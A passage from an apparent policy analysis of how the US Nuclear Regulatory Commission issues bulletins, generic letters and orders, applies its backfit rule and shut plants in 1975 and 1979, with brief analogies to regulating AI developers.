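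The auditors largely agreed. The safeguards advisories had not gone through the CRGR or the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and none issued before mid-May 2005 displayed an OMB approval number. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid number. By skipping the paperwork to save time, the agency had given licensees a legal basis for ignoring its requests.

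NRC staff replied that agency lawyers had reviewed the advisories since at least 2003 and that practice had improved since the "ad hoc days" after the attacks. The auditors were not persuaded, because other staff had told them that some advisories went out without legal review, and the security office could not produce a complete list because it had never numbered them. The need for speed was also a weak excuse, since the NRC had issued ordinary bulletins in under three weeks.

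In its 2009 directive, the NRC brought both types into the formal programme and set limits on their use. The February 2026 advisory displays an OMB number. To make something in an advisory binding, the agency can write a rule. Its 2015 rule, *Cyber Security Event Notifications*, turned reporting practices from earlier advisories into requirements.

### Following up after the document goes out

The 2005 audit also found that the programme tracked ordinary generic communications only until the NRC sent them. After that, each plant's project manager decided whether and how to track the licensee's response. Staff could use four separate, partly overlapping databases. If senior managers wanted to know what the whole industry had done about a bulletin, someone had to gather the information piece by piece.

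In March 2004 the commissioners told staff to find out whether generic communications worked. Staff began with a list of 36 bulletins and 68 generic letters and planned to examine six to ten of them. They could not agree which were most important, so they examined one generic letter and one regulatory issue summary, a type not on the list. They checked these two at twelve plants and reported that the programme was effective.

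An NRC statistician told the auditors that even the original sample would have been too small. Staff replied that they had only intended a case study, but they had not described it that way to the commissioners. People involved said that existing opinions had influenced the choice of sample, and one senior executive told the auditors that his confidence in the programme came from long experience with it. His confidence may have been justified, but a sample of two documents was too small to confirm it.

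The 2009 directive requires an agency-wide tracking system and a review of how well each bulletin or generic letter worked. Staff must do this review at closeout, when the NRC formally decides that the answers are sufficient. They do not have to review the other four types of communication. The agency has issued few bulletins and generic letters since 2009, so the review requirement has covered only a small part of what it sends.

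### Why bulletins and generic letters have become rare

By about 2019 the NRC had issued 2,000 information notices, 492 generic letters, 310 regulatory issue summaries and 192 bulletins, according to the NRC's *Summary of Regulatory Guidance Update Frequency*. It had also issued 81 security advisories and 81 threat advisories.

The NRC once issued bulletins routinely. Its *Bulletins* index has entries for every year from 1971 to 1997, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted eleven new bulletins and seven supplements in 1988. The NRC issued none from 1998 to 2000, occasional ones from 2001 to 2012, and none after that. The *Generic Letters* index shows a similar pattern, with letters every year from 1977 to 1999, none from 2000 to 2002, and none after 2016.

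Both index pages are a few years old, but the gap seems to have continued. Bulletins and generic letters both need CRGR review, and King's *Annual Report on the Review Activities* (2026) mentions only one committee review between June 2025 and May 2026, of a proposed rule. This evidence is indirect, because a bulletin can go out before its review. Information notices have continued, and the NRC's *Information Notices* (2026) lists two in the first six weeks of that year, the one on pipe linings and another on checklists in medical care.

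Generic letters declined partly because the NRC began issuing some of the same requests under other labels. Between 1983 and 1992 it sent eleven generic letters asking licensees for their operator examination schedules. It later made the same request in administrative letters, a type it has since discontinued, and then in regulatory issue summaries. Bulletins were always for urgent matters, so relabelling does not explain why they disappeared.

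The fleet has also matured. Nearly every reactor is now in the top performance category, and old plants of known designs should produce fewer urgent surprises than new ones did in the 1970s. This probably explains much of the long decline in bulletins, but not why they stopped so suddenly in 1998, because a fleet matures gradually.

The industry now solves more problems itself, partly through INPO, and the NRC can endorse an industry solution in a regulatory issue summary. Staff normally discuss a technical issue with the industry before proposing a generic letter, so licensees may agree on a remedy before staff write the letter. If this explains the decline, the decline is mostly good news. The explanation is hard to verify, though, because the NRC doesn't require written answers to a regulatory issue summary and doesn't have to check whether the summary worked.

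The required procedures explain the decline of generic letters better than the decline of bulletins. A generic letter goes through two rounds of review and a comment period, which gives staff a strong reason to choose something simpler. For a bulletin, staff can postpone most of the reviews, so the delay should not deter them when a problem is urgent. The direct cost to the agency is small. In fiscal year 2004, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation spent only $43,000 on the generic communications programme and used the equivalent of about six full-time staff.

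The timing fits the idea that the NRC was reluctant to issue bulletins and generic letters. The Senate committee criticised the agency in 1998, and the agency revised the programme in 1999, just before generic letters stopped for three years. But 1998 was already the first year without a bulletin, and the criticism came only in June, after months with none. The agency also went back to bulletins when it had a serious reason, as it did within days of the Davis-Besse discovery in 2002. It used stronger measures too, issuing ten security orders to whole classes of licensees between September 2001 and January 2005.

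The most likely explanation is that a safer fleet and more capable industry bodies reduced the need for bulletins, while political criticism and slow procedures made staff more willing to use something milder in doubtful cases. The counts cannot show how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that few of the people who would write the next bulletin have ever written one.

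## Compelling an answer and requiring a change

A licensee must answer a bulletin but can decline to do what the NRC requests in it. The NRC can then ask more questions and demand sworn answers, which is fairly easy. It can also require a change at the plant, but this is much harder because it must usually show first that the change would make the plant substantially safer at a reasonable cost. Much of the argument about generic communications comes from the difference between these two standards.

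### Sworn answers under section 50.54(f)

Under Section 50.54(f), the NRC can require a licensee to submit written statements under oath or affirmation (the secular equivalent) at any time while the plant has a licence. The statements help the agency decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Knowingly giving a false answer can lead to a fine or criminal prosecution.

The NRC can compel an answer because the recipient holds an NRC licence. If a licensee reports cracked relays in its diesel generators, the NRC can use that answer as evidence for an order to replace them. A regulator that does not license AI developers would need a separate law giving it the power to demand answers and punish false ones.

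Before requesting information from a plant, NRC staff must write down their reasons and show that the potential safety significance of the issue justifies the work of answering. The agency's executive director, or a delegate, must approve this justification. Staff don't need one if they are only checking that a plant complies with the terms on which it already holds its licence.

NRC staff do not have to show that the answers to a request for information will make any plant safer. William Travers, who had succeeded Callan as the NRC's senior staff official, told the commissioners in *Revisions to Generic Communication Program* (1999) that such a request is legally not a backfit. The lower standard is reasonable, since the NRC is often asking to find out whether other plants have the problem.

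The CRGR, the NRC's internal review committee, checks section 50.54(f) requests even when they go to a single plant, according to the NRC's *Committee to Review Generic Requirements Procedures and Internal Administrative Process*. Most reviews take weeks to arrange, but the committee must handle an urgent item within two working days. If its chairman doubts the item is urgent and cannot settle the question in that time, the executive director decides.

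### The test for a backfit

A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that the NRC imposes through a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC's *Management of Backfitting, Forward Fitting, Issue Finality, and Information Requests* (2019) repeats this definition from the backfit rule. The definition covers interpretations because the agency could otherwise change what plants must do just by reading its regulations differently. If the NRC had required B&W's customers to adopt Dunn's two conditions for stopping the emergency pumps, that would have been a backfit even though only procedures would have changed.

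Under the rule, section 50.109 of the same title of federal regulations, a change must substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. A change with a small benefit therefore fails the test even if it costs little.

The NRC does not need to pass the test in two situations. The first is when a plant must change to comply with its licence, with existing rules or orders, or with its own written commitments. The second is when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires of any licensed plant. This second exception also applies when the commissioners redefine what is adequate. No number defines adequate protection, so the commissioners have to judge it case by case.

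The courts shaped this exception. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 version of the rule, arguing that the Act did not allow the NRC to weigh cost against safety. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because its wording could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what level of safety was adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version in 1989. The NRC may therefore consider cost only when it requires safety beyond the adequate level.

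NRC staff must now do some analysis even when they use an exception. Under the adequate protection exception they must assess whether the threat is imminent, and under the compliance exception they must give some consideration to costs. The cost requirement followed a dispute with Exelon, the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. In 2015 NRC staff told the company that the plants did not comply with existing requirements on pressurizer valves, although the agency had approved the arrangement years earlier. Exelon appealed to the head of the responsible office, who rejected the appeal, and then to the executive director. In September 2016 the executive director sided with Exelon, finding that NRC staff had changed their view of what the rules required and could not use the compliance exception for that.

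Relaxing a requirement is usually much simpler. If the NRC lets plants do an inspection once a year instead of every six months, a licensee can carry on as before, so the change is voluntary and the CRGR does not review it. If the agency instead replaces the inspection with a different one that every plant must do, that is a backfit, even if the new inspection is cheaper. The rule protects licensees from any compulsory change, whether or not it costs them money.

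### An illustrative calculation

To continue the cracked relay example with invented figures, suppose the NRC wants to require the nine plants that keep the relay in a hot cabinet to install a heat-resistant one in both emergency diesels. This costs $1.5 million a plant, including engineering and testing.

As before, a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, and if both diesels then fail, the operators fail to save the core 2 percent of the time. If each diesel fails with probability *p*, independently of the other, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is 0.03 × *p*² × 0.02. The new relay brings *p* down to 3 percent. Nobody is sure how high *p* is now, so the table shows two possibilities. It assumes that an accident would cost $20 billion and that the plant will run for another 20 years, and it discounts future benefits by 7 percent a year.

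| | Old relay makes a diesel fail 20% of the time | Old relay makes a diesel fail 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of core damage now | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After the change | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reduction | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Benefit per year | $470,000 | $66,000 |
| Benefit over 20 years | $5.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

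In the first case the benefit is more than three times the cost. The reduction is probably substantial too, because the NRC's guidelines for these analyses normally set the threshold at one in 100,000 a year, unless the reactor's containment would also be likely to fail. In the second case the proposal fails both parts of the test. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would rise to $7.0 million and $1.0 million, but the results would be the same.

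If an accident would instead cost $200 billion, which is nearer to what Fukushima has cost Japan, the benefit in the second case rises to $7 million. The proposal still fails, because the reduction in risk is as small as before. A plant can therefore avoid a requirement whose benefit is several times its cost.

The NRC has to establish the failure rate. If it cannot show that the relays fail often, it cannot require the change, and the plant stays as it is. Section 50.54(f) helps a good deal, because staff can use it to make licensees supply the missing data. A diesel that fails a fifth of the time would also probably violate the plant's licence, and the NRC could then use the compliance exception instead of running the full test.

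### Orders and rules

Once the NRC has a justification, it can impose the change by order or by rule. An order modifies, suspends or revokes a licence, and the NRC can send the same order to many licensees on the same day. A licensee can demand a hearing, but the order can take effect immediately if public safety requires it.

A rule takes much longer than an order. It can take years because the NRC publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them before publishing the final text. But a rule also binds future licensees, while an order binds only the companies it names. The agency often orders a change first and later writes a rule to make it permanent.

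### Letters and orders after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. Four months later an NRC task force reported on the accident's lessons for American plants, and on 12 March 2012 the agency issued a section 50.54(f) letter and three orders.

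In the letter, the NRC told licensees to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, inspect the protections they already had, and assess their communications and staffing for an emergency that affected several reactors at once. The agency asked for this because it did not yet know which American sites faced larger hazards than their designers had assumed.

The NRC already knew enough to require three other things. The first order required every plant to have equipment and plans for keeping its reactors and spent fuel cool through a long loss of power, whatever caused it. The second required reliable vents at 31 reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, so that operators could release pressure before the containment failed. The third required better gauges for the water level in the pools that hold spent fuel, because at Fukushima nobody could tell for days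 whether the fuel was still under water. Licensees had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest.

Each order needed a legal basis. The commissioners treated the first two as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to consider cost. They did not treat the gauges as necessary in that sense, and instead exempted that order from the backfit rule. The exemption is an uncomfortable precedent because it shows that the rule is not a fixed barrier. The commissioners set the rule aside after a well-publicised accident, for a modest improvement that a numerical analysis might not have justified.

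The combination worked well because the agency matched each tool to what it knew. It required portable pumps without waiting for seven years of flood studies, but did not order plants to build flood walls before anyone had calculated how high the water could rise. If one AI developer's model were found to cross a capability threshold, a regulator could likewise require any plainly worthwhile precaution and ask the other developers to test for the capability and report under oath.

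### Documents that bind nobody still press on licensees

The NRC rarely goes as far as an order. Licensees usually do what it asks anyway, and several mechanisms push them to.

A licensee may answer a bulletin with a voluntary written commitment, such as a promise to replace a part. It can later change most commitments through its own procedures, sometimes after telling the NRC. But the backfit rule's exception for compliance also covers written commitments, so if a licensee does not keep one, the NRC can require it to do what it promised without showing that the benefit justifies the cost.

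Inspectors also put pressure on plants. When the NRC wants to know what plants have done about a problem, it can send its inspectors a temporary instruction to find out on site. Inspectors can ask why a plant declined a request, though they cannot cite it for declining. They also decide which of the plant's other problems to look into.

Even an information notice has some force, because it goes into each licensee's required programme for reviewing operating experience. If a licensee ignores the notice and then suffers the failure it described, the NRC may hold that against it. *Use of Industry Operational Experience in Lieu of Information Notices* (Travers, 1999) reports that the agency's enforcement policy in the late 1990s listed both NRC and industry notices among its examples of missed opportunities to find a problem. A warning from a private body could therefore count against a licensee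 in a government proceeding.

After the notice arrives, a company can no longer say that its engineers had never heard of the cracked relay and were merely unlucky when it failed. It has to explain why it did not check, which gives its managers a good reason to check and to keep a record showing that they did.

### The industry's complaint in the late 1990s

Licensees resented this pressure. The NRC had tightened its operating standards after Three Mile Island, and companies felt that its detailed demands distracted them from the most important risks, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). By the mid-1990s their complaints had reached Congress, whose members pressed the agency to set more objective criteria and give companies more freedom in how to meet them.

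In 1998, the Senate Committee on Appropriations and the Nuclear Energy Institute made more specific criticisms of generic communications. In his reply, Travers maintained that only a rule or order can legally impose a requirement. But he acknowledged that licensees felt obliged to act on requests. For that reason, staff already had to treat a requested action as a possible backfit under NRC procedures.

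This safeguard was weaker than it sounds. Most generic communications requested no action. When one did, NRC staff said the action was needed to comply with existing rules, so the cost-benefit test did not apply and nobody ran it. The industry's charge was therefore largely correct on this point. The NRC was asking plants to make changes without working out whether they were worth making, relying on an exception that only it interpreted.

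The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted staff to stop using the compliance exception with broadly worded standards, such as the general criteria for reactor design. The request was understandable, because staff could read almost any new idea into a sufficiently general rule. Travers refused because the agency's lawyers considered its past use of the exception defensible. He offered instead to have staff do a simplified cost-benefit comparison whenever they invoked the exception.

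The institute also proposed two limits on section 50.54(f). The NRC would use it only for information that licensees already had, and only when the problem was serious enough that it might change, suspend or revoke a licence. The agency rightly rejected both. The first limit would have stopped it from asking about relay cabinets that a company had never inspected. The second would have made it partly decide whether a problem might justify action against a licence before it could request the information it needed to decide.

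Travers did agree that staff would first try to get information by other means and cite section 50.54(f) only if those failed. The NRC had been citing the rule routinely, partly because the industry had earlier criticised it for not naming the regulations it was acting under. The restraint does not seem to have lasted, because the 2009 directive again allows staff to require a written answer to any generic letter.

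The dispute changed the agency's practice as well as its wording. From August 1998, NRC staff needed early support from senior managers before preparing a generic communication, and they had to consider alternatives. By May 1999, they had dropped several proposed documents after the industry offered its own solutions. This is direct evidence for one explanation of why generic letters became rare.

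According to Travers, electricity companies had once disliked voluntary solutions because they could usually pass on the cost of a formal NRC requirement to their customers, but not the cost of something they had volunteered to do. A company in that position may prefer that the NRC require a change rather than request it.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics say the NRC requires too little, partly because of the backfit rule. The best evidence is what the agency did after its first Fukushima orders.

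In late 2012 NRC staff recommended filters for the new containment vents, to trap radioactive material if operators had to open the vents after the core had melted. Their calculations did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs, but they recommended the filters because of factors that were hard to quantify, such as the uncertainty of severe accidents and the damage that contaminated land does. The commissioners declined to order filters. In 2013 they required vents that would work after a core had melted, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required filtering. By then NRC staff had calculated that the risk to any one person living nearby was already so low that no version of the proposal would count as a substantial gain.

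In a second decision, in January 2019, the commissioners approved a rule making the emergency-equipment order permanent. The draft would also have required plants to prepare for the earthquake and flood hazards they had recalculated in response to the 2012 letter, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement. The majority thought the agency had not justified it for every plant and could deal with the new estimates plant by plant. Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants would be prepared only for hazard estimates the NRC knew were out of date.

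Defenders of the backfit rule can reply that it worked as intended in both cases. Safety engineers have limited time, and if they use it on improvements of little value, they have less for the ones that matter. A plant's owner also needs some assurance that the terms of its licence will not change with every new set of officials. These are good arguments for having some test, but they are weaker as a defence of this one, because its result depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss, and neither number is well known.

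The two complaints are less opposed than they seem, because the difficulty of justifying requirements, which the critics objected to, helped cause the requests that the industry objected to. When a requirement is hard to justify, an official who is worried about a problem will be tempted to send a request instead and rely on the agency's authority to get compliance. Making formal requirements even harder to justify would probably push more of the NRC's work into informal channels, unless the agency also became less willing to act at all.

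### The overhaul of 2026

The NRC is now rewriting most of its rules. President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, and section 5 requires the agency to review its regulations and guidance and revise them wholesale, according to the NRC's (2026) summary in the Federal Register. Two of the resulting proposals concern how the agency imposes changes.

It issued the first on 1 July 2026. The executive order had called for tighter limits on when the NRC may demand changes to a reactor's design after construction has begun. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency would do this by removing "increased standardization" from the grounds on which the commissioners can order changes to a design they have already certified. The change affects new reactors and does not alter the backfit test for the existing fleet. It may still matter for sharing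 lessons, because the more alike plants are, the easier it is to tell whether a fault at one exists at the others.

The same proposal would extend the maximum term of a licence to manufacture reactors in a factory from 15 years to 40. The NRC says this would not reduce safety, because it could still impose new requirements if a problem emerged. That is true, but the safety case for a long licence would then depend more on the agency's power to require changes partway through.

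The second proposal, from September 2026, would apply to existing plants and would also change the rules on telephone reports. According to Hale, one of its aims is to update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which the backfit rule governs. If the update raised the bar for "substantial", fleet-wide obligations would become rarer, while clearer guidance on the exceptions might make them quicker to impose.

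Neither proposal was final at the start of September. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists planned dates of 26 February 2027 for the final version of the July proposal and 31 March 2027 for the September one. It also lists a rule that would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, one of the bodies that reviews generic letters before the NRC issues them.

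Members of Congress have criticized the speed and number of these changes. On 18 September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman, Ho Nieh. They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision and questioned whether the agency had evaluated their combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They gave Nieh 15 days to provide information including the justification for each significant change, all formal dissents by NRC staff, and the criteria for deciding that the new rules protect people as well as the old ones. The 1998 complaint that the NRC required too much had also come from the Senate Appropriations Committee.

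One of Murray and Kaptur's questions depends on the backfit rule, though they did not mention it. They asked what would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. The agency can usually relax a rule without a backfit analysis, because licensees can carry on as before. Once plants have changed their equipment or procedures to take advantage of the relaxation, making them change back would be a backfit. The NRC would then have to show that restoring the requirement would substantially improve safety at a justifiable cost, or that the public was not adequately protected without it.

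## When one plant's defect shut other plants: 1975 and 1979

The NRC's orders after Fukushima let American plants keep running while their owners made changes. Three times between January 1975 and May 1979, the NRC took the much bigger step of closing plants that had reported nothing wrong, or causing them to close, because of a discovery elsewhere. It used a different legal route each time.

### Cracked pipes at Dresden

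On 28 January 1975 Commonwealth Edison, which ran the Dresden plant in Illinois, telephoned the NRC to report five cracks in the core spray pipes of Unit 2. Core spray is an emergency system that showers the reactor core with water if the normal cooling water is lost. Workers had taken off the insulation for a routine inspection and seen moisture seeping out. The cracks went through the metal close to where the pipes join the reactor vessel, so a break there could have drained the reactor and disabled part of the core spray system.

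Dresden 2 is a boiling-water reactor, a type that makes steam in the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Pipe Cracking in U.S. BWRs* reports that such cracks were found in six American reactors of this type between 1965 and September 1974. An undated newspaper item, *21 Nuke Plants Closed*, reports that the NRC's predecessor had already ordered 21 plants to shut down and check for cracks. Four days before the telephone call, the NRC had told licensees in *Bulletin 74-010B* (1975) about new cracks in some narrower pipes at Dresden 2.

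In January, the NRC had good reason to suspect other boiling-water reactors because they shared a design and there had been a run of similar failures, but it did not yet know why the pipes were cracking. In October, a study group found that the cracking came from a combination of stress left by welding, steel that the heat of welding had made prone to corrosion, and oxygen in the cooling water.

In *Bulletin 75-01* (1975), dated two days after the call, the NRC gave operators of boiling-water reactors 20 days to examine the welds in their core spray lines and a sample of welds in other pipes. The operators had 72 hours to telephone with a schedule and, once they had finished, 24 hours to report the results. Devanney's *a 50 million dollar hairline crack* gives the usual account, that the NRC ordered 23 reactors to shut down the day after the call. The bulletin contains no shutdown order and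 no count of reactors, so the figure of 23 relies on Devanney's account.

Plants did shut down, presumably because nobody can examine welds beside the vessel of a running reactor. The title of a congressional hearing on 5 February refers to inspections "which resulted in shutdown of certain nuclear powerplants". Two days later, in *Bulletin 75-001A* (1975), the NRC confirmed some easier terms it had already given operators by telephone or in person. For example, they could skip pipes of two inches or less, and where several branches were alike they needed to check only one. The NRC set no separate condition for restarting, so a plant that had done the inspection and had nothing to repair could restart.

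Devanney, a critic of the NRC, thinks the shutdowns were a waste. The $50 million in Devanney's title is one cent for each of the roughly 5 billion kilowatt-hours that 23 reactors of 900 megawatts would generate in ten days. That is a fair rough estimate, although a plant might have lost less because it could choose when to shut down within a 20-day period. The rest of the argument is weaker, because Devanney describes a single crack too small to leak any moisture, while the licensee had reported five cracks and found them because they were seeping.

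Devanney also writes that the other reactors had no cracks. The NRC's history doesn't settle this, because its count of 16 incidents in core spray pipes before July 1975 combines American and foreign reactors. It does show that the problem was real and that one round of inspections did not end it. The history lists another 17 incidents in core spray pipes by January 1979, along with 13 in the large pipes that circulate water through the reactor. Operators found many of the later cracks because they were looking harder.

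### The earthquake calculation

The second case began with a valve that was heavier than its drawings showed. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that had designed the piping at Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, was correcting the weight in its calculations when it found that some emergency cooling pipes might not withstand an earthquake. The firm told the plant's manager on 2 October 1978. The licensee, Duquesne Light, telephoned the NRC on 25 October and reported two weeks later that the pipes were acceptable after all.

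According to the chronology in the NRC's June 1979 letter to Representative John Dingell, an NRC inspector asked within days of the first report how anyone knew that the error was limited to those pipes, that system and Beaver Valley. Getting an answer took four months. Duquesne Light attributed the discrepancy to a newer computer program that used more cautious methods. The inspector's office sent a memo to headquarters in January, then found in early February that nobody had formally referred the problem to the reactor specialists. Stone & Webster would not send the computer run, which it considered proprietary, so everyone had to wait for a meeting on 8 March.

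NRC staff believed both programs were sound until that meeting, where they learned that the older one added up earthquake loads incorrectly.

An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down at the same time. In a pipe with bends, each motion can load the same spot, sometimes in opposite directions. The program calculated the largest load from each motion separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so opposing loads cancelled out. But the peaks can come at different moments, and then they don't cancel. For peak loads of 10 from one motion and −8 from the other, the old program gave a total of 2. Ignoring the signs gives 18, and newer programs, which take the square root of the sum of the squares, give 12.8.

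Stone & Webster had used the same computer code for safety piping at four other reactors: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. This connected the plants much more directly than in 1975. The same faulty arithmetic had been used for all five, so nobody had to argue that they were similar.

The NRC had earlier chances to catch the error. It had published the correct method in December 1974 but did not check whether older plants had used a wrong one, as it acknowledged in *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. Its Reactor Safety Study, a large estimate of accident risks that used Surry as a model, had noted that the plant's method was incorrect. The study's engineers did not pursue the problem because they thought the program ignored the loads' plus and minus signs, which would have overstated the loads.

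### Five orders in one day

The NRC moved quickly once its staff understood the error. Duquesne Light stopped generating power at Beaver Valley on 9 March. NRC engineers spent the weekend at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston, where the first new calculations showed pipes stressed beyond the allowed limits. On 13 March Harold Denton, head of the NRC's reactor office, issued orders for all five reactors.

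The legal form was an order to show cause, in which the NRC tells a licensee to explain why it should not have to do something. Denton made these orders effective immediately, so licensees had to comply before explaining. The NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for Beaver Valley gave the plant 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, with its cooling water below boiling point, and gave the licensee 20 days to answer under oath or ask for a hearing. To restart, the licensee had to recalculate the loads on all affected safety piping with a sound program, fix whatever failed, and wait for a further order.

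All five reactors were due to be in cold shutdown by the night of 15 March, one week after the meeting and 20 weeks after Duquesne Light's first call. Two of them, Beaver Valley and Surry 2, were already shut down when the orders came.

The NRC expected the shutdowns to last about a month, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), but they lasted much longer. The table uses the daily cost of replacement power that the NRC worked out with the utilities, minus the cost of the nuclear fuel saved. The totals multiply that figure by the number of days each order was in effect, so they assume that nothing else would have shut the plants during that time.

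| Reactor | Net cost per day | NRC allowed restart | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | $450,000 | 24 May 1979 | $32 million |
| FitzPatrick | $330,000 | 14 August 1979 | $51 million |
| Surry 1 | $340,000 | 22 August 1979 | $55 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | $160,000 | August 1979 | $25 million |

That comes to about $160 million. Beaver Valley's power was the cheapest to replace because its owners burned coal. Replacing the other three plants' power took about 75,000 barrels of oil a day.

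### Were the orders worth it?

Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that, instead of shutting the plants, the NRC could safely have had them run at lower power, keep an earthquake watch or put more staff on duty. The NRC replied convincingly to Dingell that lower power would not reduce the temperature and pressure in the pipes, that nobody can forecast earthquakes, and that extra staff cannot strengthen a pipe support.

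Cost is a harder objection. Denton told reporters that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. Devanney objects to this in *without regard to economic and social*, given that the supports would have been at risk only in an earthquake as large as any on record in the region. That understates the danger, because some parts might have exceeded their limits in smaller earthquakes. The new calculations led Beaver Valley to change six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one joint. The NRC thought that about 5 percent of the loads there might have stayed within their limits only if the shaking was less than half as strong as the plant was designed for. It expected such shaking at intervals of hundreds of years or more.

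A rough calculation still favours Devanney. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 a year for each reactor, and the NRC estimated that the newly found weaknesses made one three or four times as likely. The four reactors in the table lost about a year and a half of operation between them. On those numbers, the shutdowns prevented roughly a one-in-5,000 chance of a core melt. Preventing that risk is worth $4 million if an accident costs $20 billion and $40 million if it costs $200 billion, both well short of $160 million.

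But Denton did not have those estimates on 13 March. He knew that a single earthquake might both break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency system meant to cope with such a break, and he didn't know how many pipes were affected. The case for closing the plants was strong then, but weaker by the summer, when engineers knew much more about which pipes were affected.

### The other reactors with the same error

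The NRC first alerted the rest of the industry on 23 March in an information notice, *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979). *Bulletin 79-07* (1979), issued on 14 April, gave every licensee of an operating plant ten days to report whether anyone had used the faulty method on its safety piping and to supply the relevant parts of the computer program. Companies building plants had 45 days. Any licensee that found the method had to submit a plan for redoing the analysis and estimate how well its plant would withstand an earthquake in the meantime.

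The answers showed that others besides Stone & Webster had made the error. By October the NRC's list included 25 operating reactors, five of them the original ones, and the agency had not ordered any of the other 20 to shut because of the error. At most of those 20, the method had affected only a few systems. At four it had been used extensively, as at Beaver Valley. Two of the four, both at Brunswick in North Carolina, shut voluntarily. Indian Point 3 in New York was down for refuelling and had to finish the work before restarting. Salem 1 in New Jersey got a letter calling for immediate action.

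So the same error could shut one plant and leave another running. How much the error weakened a plant's safety case mattered more than the error itself, and the NRC could judge this because it had asked the plants. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a later review of the replies by the contractor Parameter, Inc., concludes that the NRC could close the bulletin for 111 of 124 facilities and should follow up at the other 13.

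### Plants of the same make as Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island happened fifteen days after the seismic orders. The NRC did not immediately shut the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors. It sent their operators a bulletin on 1 April and had written to every operating plant in the country by 14 April, according to the NRC's *Report of the Bulletins and Orders Task Force* (1980). The NRC told operators not to override automatic safety systems without careful review, or to act on one instrument reading when they could check another. Dunn had tried to pass on much the same lesson fourteen months earlier.

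In its haste, the NRC also told operators to keep some of the main cooling pumps running during a leak, an instruction it had to revise in July after more analysis. Westinghouse, another reactor maker, had recommended the opposite before the accident.

Meanwhile, NRC staff had concluded that Babcock & Wilcox reactors were unusually sensitive to disturbances in their feedwater, partly because of the design of their steam generators. After a week of meetings in late April, the licensees of the other plants with these reactors agreed to shut down and make changes. Duke Power closed one of its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina on 28 April, a month after the accident. According to the NRC's *Notice of Authorization to Resume Operation*, it was to close the others on 12 and 19 May unless it first made certain changes, such as making the emergency feedwater pumps start automatically. On 7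 May the commissioners voted five to nothing to turn the agreements for Oconee and for Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, into orders (Chilk, 1979, *Affirmation Session*).

Senator Gary Hart asked why the NRC had closed five plants within days over a hypothetical earthquake but had let reactors like the one that had just melted run for weeks. The agency answered that one earthquake could defeat several protections at once, whereas an accident like Three Mile Island required a series of failures and mistakes that operators now knew to avoid. This was partly reasonable, since operators had made the worst mistake. But the same series had already happened twice at Babcock & Wilcox plants in eighteen months, so the agency seems to have been a little too confident that operators would prevent it.

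In a petition on 10 May, the Union of Concerned Scientists called for the immediate closure of all three Oconee reactors. It argued that the NRC had allowed two of them to keep running for fear of a power shortage, and that the region had plenty of spare capacity. The commissioners replied that safety did not require an immediate shutdown of all three and that they had not considered the power supply in reaching this view. One commissioner, Peter Bradford, added that the power supply had been relevant to his own judgement about timing.

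Rancho Seco's shutdown raised similar worries in California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion* (1979) describes a resulting inquiry, opened on 30 April, into how the state's utilities would help one another in a shortage. The plant stayed closed for about two months, which would have cost $20 million to $27 million at the daily costs the NRC had calculated for the oil-burning utilities in the East.

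The dispute there was about restarting. Under the NRC's *Order* (1979), the plant could reopen once Denton confirmed that the licensee had made the specified short-term changes, and longer-term changes could follow. Bradford would have preferred another vote by the commissioners. Opponents went to court, but in *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. United States of America* (1979) the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the NRC's order of 21 June, and six days later the agency let the plant resume. In later hearings, the California Energy Commission argued that the requirements had been "devised virtually overnight" and favoured whatever could be finished quickly. The charge is serious because the licensee had helped to negotiate the requirements it then had to meet.

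### What the shutdowns had in common

In both cases the plants had something in common, and the more precisely the NRC could identify it, the fewer plants it had to disrupt. In 1975 it knew only that cracks kept appearing in one type of reactor, so it had to make every operator of that type inspect for them. In 1979 it could identify five reactors by a piece of computer code they shared.

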